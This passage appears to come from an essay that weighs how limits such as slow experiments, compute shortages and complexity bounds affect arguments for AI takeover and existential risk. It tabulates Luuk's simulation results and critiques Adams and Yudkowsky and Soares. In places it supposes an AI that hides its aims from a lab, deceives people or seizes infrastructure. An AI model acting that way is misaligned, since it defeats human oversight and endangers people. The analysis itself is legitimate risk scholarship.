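For example, suppose that one of 1,000 samples is contaminated and a test takes a day. Testing the samples one after another would take about 500 days on average. A cleverer tester numbers the samples from 0 to 999 in binary, using ten digits, and prepares one mixture for each digit, containing a drop of every sample that has a 1 in that position. The tester runs all ten tests on the same day and reads off the contaminated sample's number, with a positive result meaning 1 and a negative result meaning 0. Testing all 1,000 samples separately on the same day would be just as quick but would take 100 times as many tests.

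The tester still can't finish in less than a day without a faster test. If each experiment depends on the result of the one before, a research programme takes at least as long as its longest chain of experiments. This limit also applies to AI research. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* describes the objection that AI researchers need more and more experiments as the easy ideas run out, and that these experiments use computing power.

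A minimum time protects people only if they notice the danger and use the time to respond. A laboratory could spend two years running experiments for an AI whose purpose nobody there understood, and the delay might not stop an AI that hid its aims.

### Luuk's bound on better guesses

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tried to calculate how much intelligence can speed up research that depends on tests. Hendrik Luuk, who works at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, imagines an agent with a list of ideas, a fraction r of which would work. Every test takes the same time, whoever runs it. Intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β the agent picks the best idea on the list, and otherwise it picks one at random. The chance that its next test succeeds is then

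β + (1 − β)r.

The speed-up is one agent's chance of success divided by the other's. For example, a perfect chooser has β = 1, and a weaker agent might have β = 0.1. If half the ideas work, the perfect chooser is 1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 1.8 times as fast. If one idea in 20 works, it is 6.9 times as fast, and if one in a million works, just under 10 times. The speed-up can't exceed the ratio of the two intelligence levels, here 10, however hard the search is.

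Luuk then simulated agents making up to 100 possible discoveries, some of which they could test only after making others. Most versions added useless ideas to the list, up to nine for each possible discovery. A test took one unit of time in digital settings and 100 in physical ones. In two versions, ten key discoveries also needed permission, which made their tests 20 times as long in the digital setting and five times as long in the physical one. Luuk ran each version 100 times at each of five intelligence levels. The table gives the average time an ordinary agent (β = 0.1) and a superintelligent one (β = 0.9) took to finish every discovery within reach, so the speed-up could be at most 9.

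| Setting | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, 70% known at the start, no useless ideas added | 22 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Digital, 70% known, three useless ideas per possible discovery | 98 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital, 10% known, nine useless ideas per possible discovery | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| The same, with permissions | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical, 10% known, nine useless ideas per possible discovery | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
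| The same, with permissions | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Luuk argues that anyone who predicts a fast takeoff faces a dilemma. Intelligence brings a large speed-up only when most ideas are useless, but in the physical world, searching through those ideas requires slow tests, so the work takes a long time anyway. In the physical setting without permissions, even a perfect chooser needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 in the matching digital setting. Luuk accepts that purely digital work is an exception, because a search through many useless ideas can still be quick there.

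How long the agents take depends on the length of each physical test. If a test takes 100 hours, the superintelligent agent finishes in about six weeks and the ordinary one in a year. If it takes 100 days, the superintelligent agent needs under three years and the ordinary one 24. Neither test length allows a takeoff in days, but six weeks would be very little warning.

The bound of ten is much less informative than it looks, because it follows from assuming that the ordinary agent has a β of 0.1. Such an agent picks the best idea on its list at least one time in ten, even if the list contains a million. Chemists might have a million candidate molecules, only one of which works. If their first choice is right one time in a thousand, which is a thousand times better than chance, their β is about 0.001 and a perfect chooser could be about 1,000 times as fast. Nobody has measured β for human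 scientists, and it probably falls as problems get harder. The claim that the bound doesn't depend on difficulty holds only if β stays the same.

Luuk also simulated much weaker agents. Against one with a β of 0.0009, the superintelligent agent could in theory be 1,000 times as fast, but in the physical setting it was only 82 times as fast. Much of the gap arises because the list has only 1,000 ideas, so even a blind search ends within 1,000 tests, while the superintelligent agent needed about ten.

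The model also fixes how long a test takes, which Luuk calls its strongest assumption. A superintelligence might invent instruments that make later tests much faster, and Luuk accepts that the simulation doesn't capture this. The agents run one test at a time and learn only whether an idea works. Luuk argues that more informative tests would add little, because the perfect chooser already wastes almost no tests. That is a good reply about the number of tests, but an agent could still save time by running tests in parallel. If ten discoveries each need a 100-hour test, and the longest sequence in which each depends on the one before is three discoveries long, an agent that runs independent tests in parallel finishes in 300 hours instead of 1,000.

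The simulation therefore illustrates the sceptic's point about waiting well, but its figures for the speed-up are mostly consequences of the assumptions.

### Five claims about risk

Arguments for existential risk rely on several claims, and a limit that undermines one may not affect another. If no program could match a human mind, or if nobody could ever train one that did, then takeoff, machine-invented technology and large numbers of human-level copies would all be impossible or much less likely. The table covers the other limits and assumes that each is real.

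| Claim about risk | Limits that weaken it | Limits that leave it untouched |
|---|---|---|
| An AI goes from human level to far beyond it in days | Shrinking returns to research; the time and computing power that training and experiments take; a need for new chips | Undecidability; worst-case hardness; the ultimate limits of physics, which are far away |
| A superintelligence invents decisive technology with few or no experiments | Physical tests that nobody can shorten; simulations that cost too much; a ceiling near human ability | Undecidability; slow self-improvement, if the AI gets there in the end |
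| Human-level AIs become numerous enough to overpower people | A shortage of chips and electricity | Any ceiling at or above human ability; shrinking returns; worst-case hardness |
| People use AI to cause a catastrophe | Limits on the particular task, such as a need for scarce materials or slow tests | Limits on general or superhuman intelligence |
| People gradually hand over control and can't take it back | Anything that keeps machines worse or more expensive than people at most work | Any ceiling at or above human ability; slow takeoff; slow experiments |

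Undecidability doesn't weaken any of these claims, because it limits people at least as much as machines. If the theorem that nobody can contain a superintelligence matters in practice, it increases the risk.

#### Takeoff in days

This claim is the most vulnerable to arguments from limits. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines how long each generation of AI takes to produce the next. Growth can't reach infinity at a fixed date unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero, but growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity.

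A minimum time per generation of AI is a good argument against a takeoff within days but a poor one against a takeoff within a year or two. If each generation needed at least a month of training and tests, there could be no more than 12 in a year. But if each were twice as capable as the last, the twelfth would be 4,096 times as capable as the AI that started the process.

#### New technology without experiments

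Ajeya Cotra, whose forecast of human-level AI used biological anchors, has argued that a large population of superhuman AIs would probably invent technologies such as molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) divides this claim into two parts. It describes the first part, that AIs would improve very quickly after automating AI research, as quite plausible. The second part is how long a particular technology would then take to develop, and hardly anyone has worked that out, even for a vast number of expert AIs.

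Epoch AI proposes picking one technology, stating how many AIs there are and what equipment they can use, and estimating the time needed. The only public example it could think of is by Damon Binder, who designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks. Such calculations can work long before anyone builds the technology. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. Epoch AI admits that it chose its examples to make the point and that we don't see all the failures.

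Without an estimate for a particular technology, a sceptic who says that decisive technology must take decades has as little evidence as someone who says it will take a year.

#### Many human-level copies

This claim doesn't require machines to exceed human ability, so most of the limits that sceptics cite are irrelevant to it. To reject it, a sceptic has to argue that human-level machines are impossible or will stay scarce. Scarcity may be a constraint for a while, but how long depends on how much computing each copy needs.

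The claim also needs a reason to expect the copies to act against people, and computing theory can't provide or refute one. Copies that did what their owners wanted could still concentrate a great deal of power in the owners' hands.

#### Misuse by people

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that human misuse may begin with a system that works as intended. The system needs no goals of its own and needn't be better than people at everything. A program that was excellent at one dangerous task and useless at the rest would be enough, and a limit on general intelligence wouldn't prevent people from building one.

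Limits on the particular task matter more to risk than limits on intelligence. Someone who wanted to build a weapon would still need materials, equipment and time for tests. An attack on software needs much less, since computers can test it quickly.

The claim that AI could cause severe harm is also weaker than the claim that it could cause an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people are spread across the world and live in different circumstances, so an argument for extinction has to explain why the survivors couldn't adapt or recover. They don't estimate how likely this is. A sceptic can accept that misuse could kill many people and still doubt that it would end humanity's future, but computational limits don't support that doubt.

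#### Gradual loss of influence

People may lose control of AI systems without a sudden disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how organisations could hand more and more decisions to AI systems until they lacked the knowledge and staff to manage without them. A company might keep the legal right to switch a system off but have no workable alternative to it. They count this as an existential catastrophe only if the loss of control is permanent, and they stress that delegation alone doesn't make the loss permanent, because people may still be able to reverse it.

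The machines in this scenario need only be good and cheap enough for people to prefer them. They don't have to improve themselves, invent anything or solve hard problems exactly. A slower takeoff would give institutions more time to adapt, but also to become dependent. A sceptic would do better to argue about institutions and politics, either that people will insist on making important decisions themselves or that they will be able to reverse the arrangement if it goes wrong.

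### Using the table on two texts

In Pebblebed's essay, Keith Adams argues from worst-case hardness that hard problems will constrain any AI as they constrain people. He believes worries about superintelligence are "at best not falsifiable enough to justify extreme measures", such as banning whole branches of computing research. He also thinks most people who fear that AI will end human life or employment are mistaken.

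According to the table, worst-case hardness mainly affects the claim about new technology. It would matter, for instance, if an AI had to simulate a large molecule exactly. It has little bearing on the other claims, most clearly the one about employment. An employer needs a machine that does a job as well as a person for less money, and people do their jobs without solving NP-hard problems exactly.

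Adams also complains that people who fear superintelligence skip over its computing limits and ask whether it could deceive people, seize the power grid or coerce a student into mixing chemicals. But none of those requires enormous computing power. People have deceived and coerced one another throughout history, and hackers have cut off electricity to whole districts. Adams would need to show that doing these things much better than people is intractable.

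His demand for stronger evidence before governments take extreme measures is reasonable and doesn't depend on computational hardness. It also applies to sceptics. Anyone who uses complexity theory to reassure people has to identify the task that an AI would need to perform but couldn't.

The table lists slow physical tests as a limit that weakens the claim about new technology. In their page about experiments, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this limit is real but argue that it is much weaker than it may seem. One of their examples is the Human Genome Project, which its planners expected to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, with most of the genome mapped in the final two years by improved methods.

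This example supports them only in part. The whole project took 13% less time than planned. Since most of the work took two years, researchers might have finished in under four if they had started with the final methods. But they spent the earlier years developing those methods, and the example doesn't show how quickly a superintelligence could have developed them.

Their other main example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. They argue that careful thinkers could tell it was correct before astronomers tested it during the 1919 eclipse, because it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. This is a fair example of how far reasoning can go with old data, but other theories have looked convincing and failed. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, although each looked promising in the laboratory. A superintelligence would presumably predict these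 failures better than people do, but nobody knows how much better it could do with existing data.

The page therefore gives good reasons to expect an AI to need fewer and faster experiments than human scientists, but it doesn't estimate how long the experiments for any dangerous technology would take. To find out, a reader would have to work out how many tests must be done one after another and how short each could be. If the total came to many years, a sudden win by an AI with a new invention would be much less plausible. Yudkowsky and Soares could still argue that an AI might win with many copies of itself and existing technology, or by waiting until the experiments were done.
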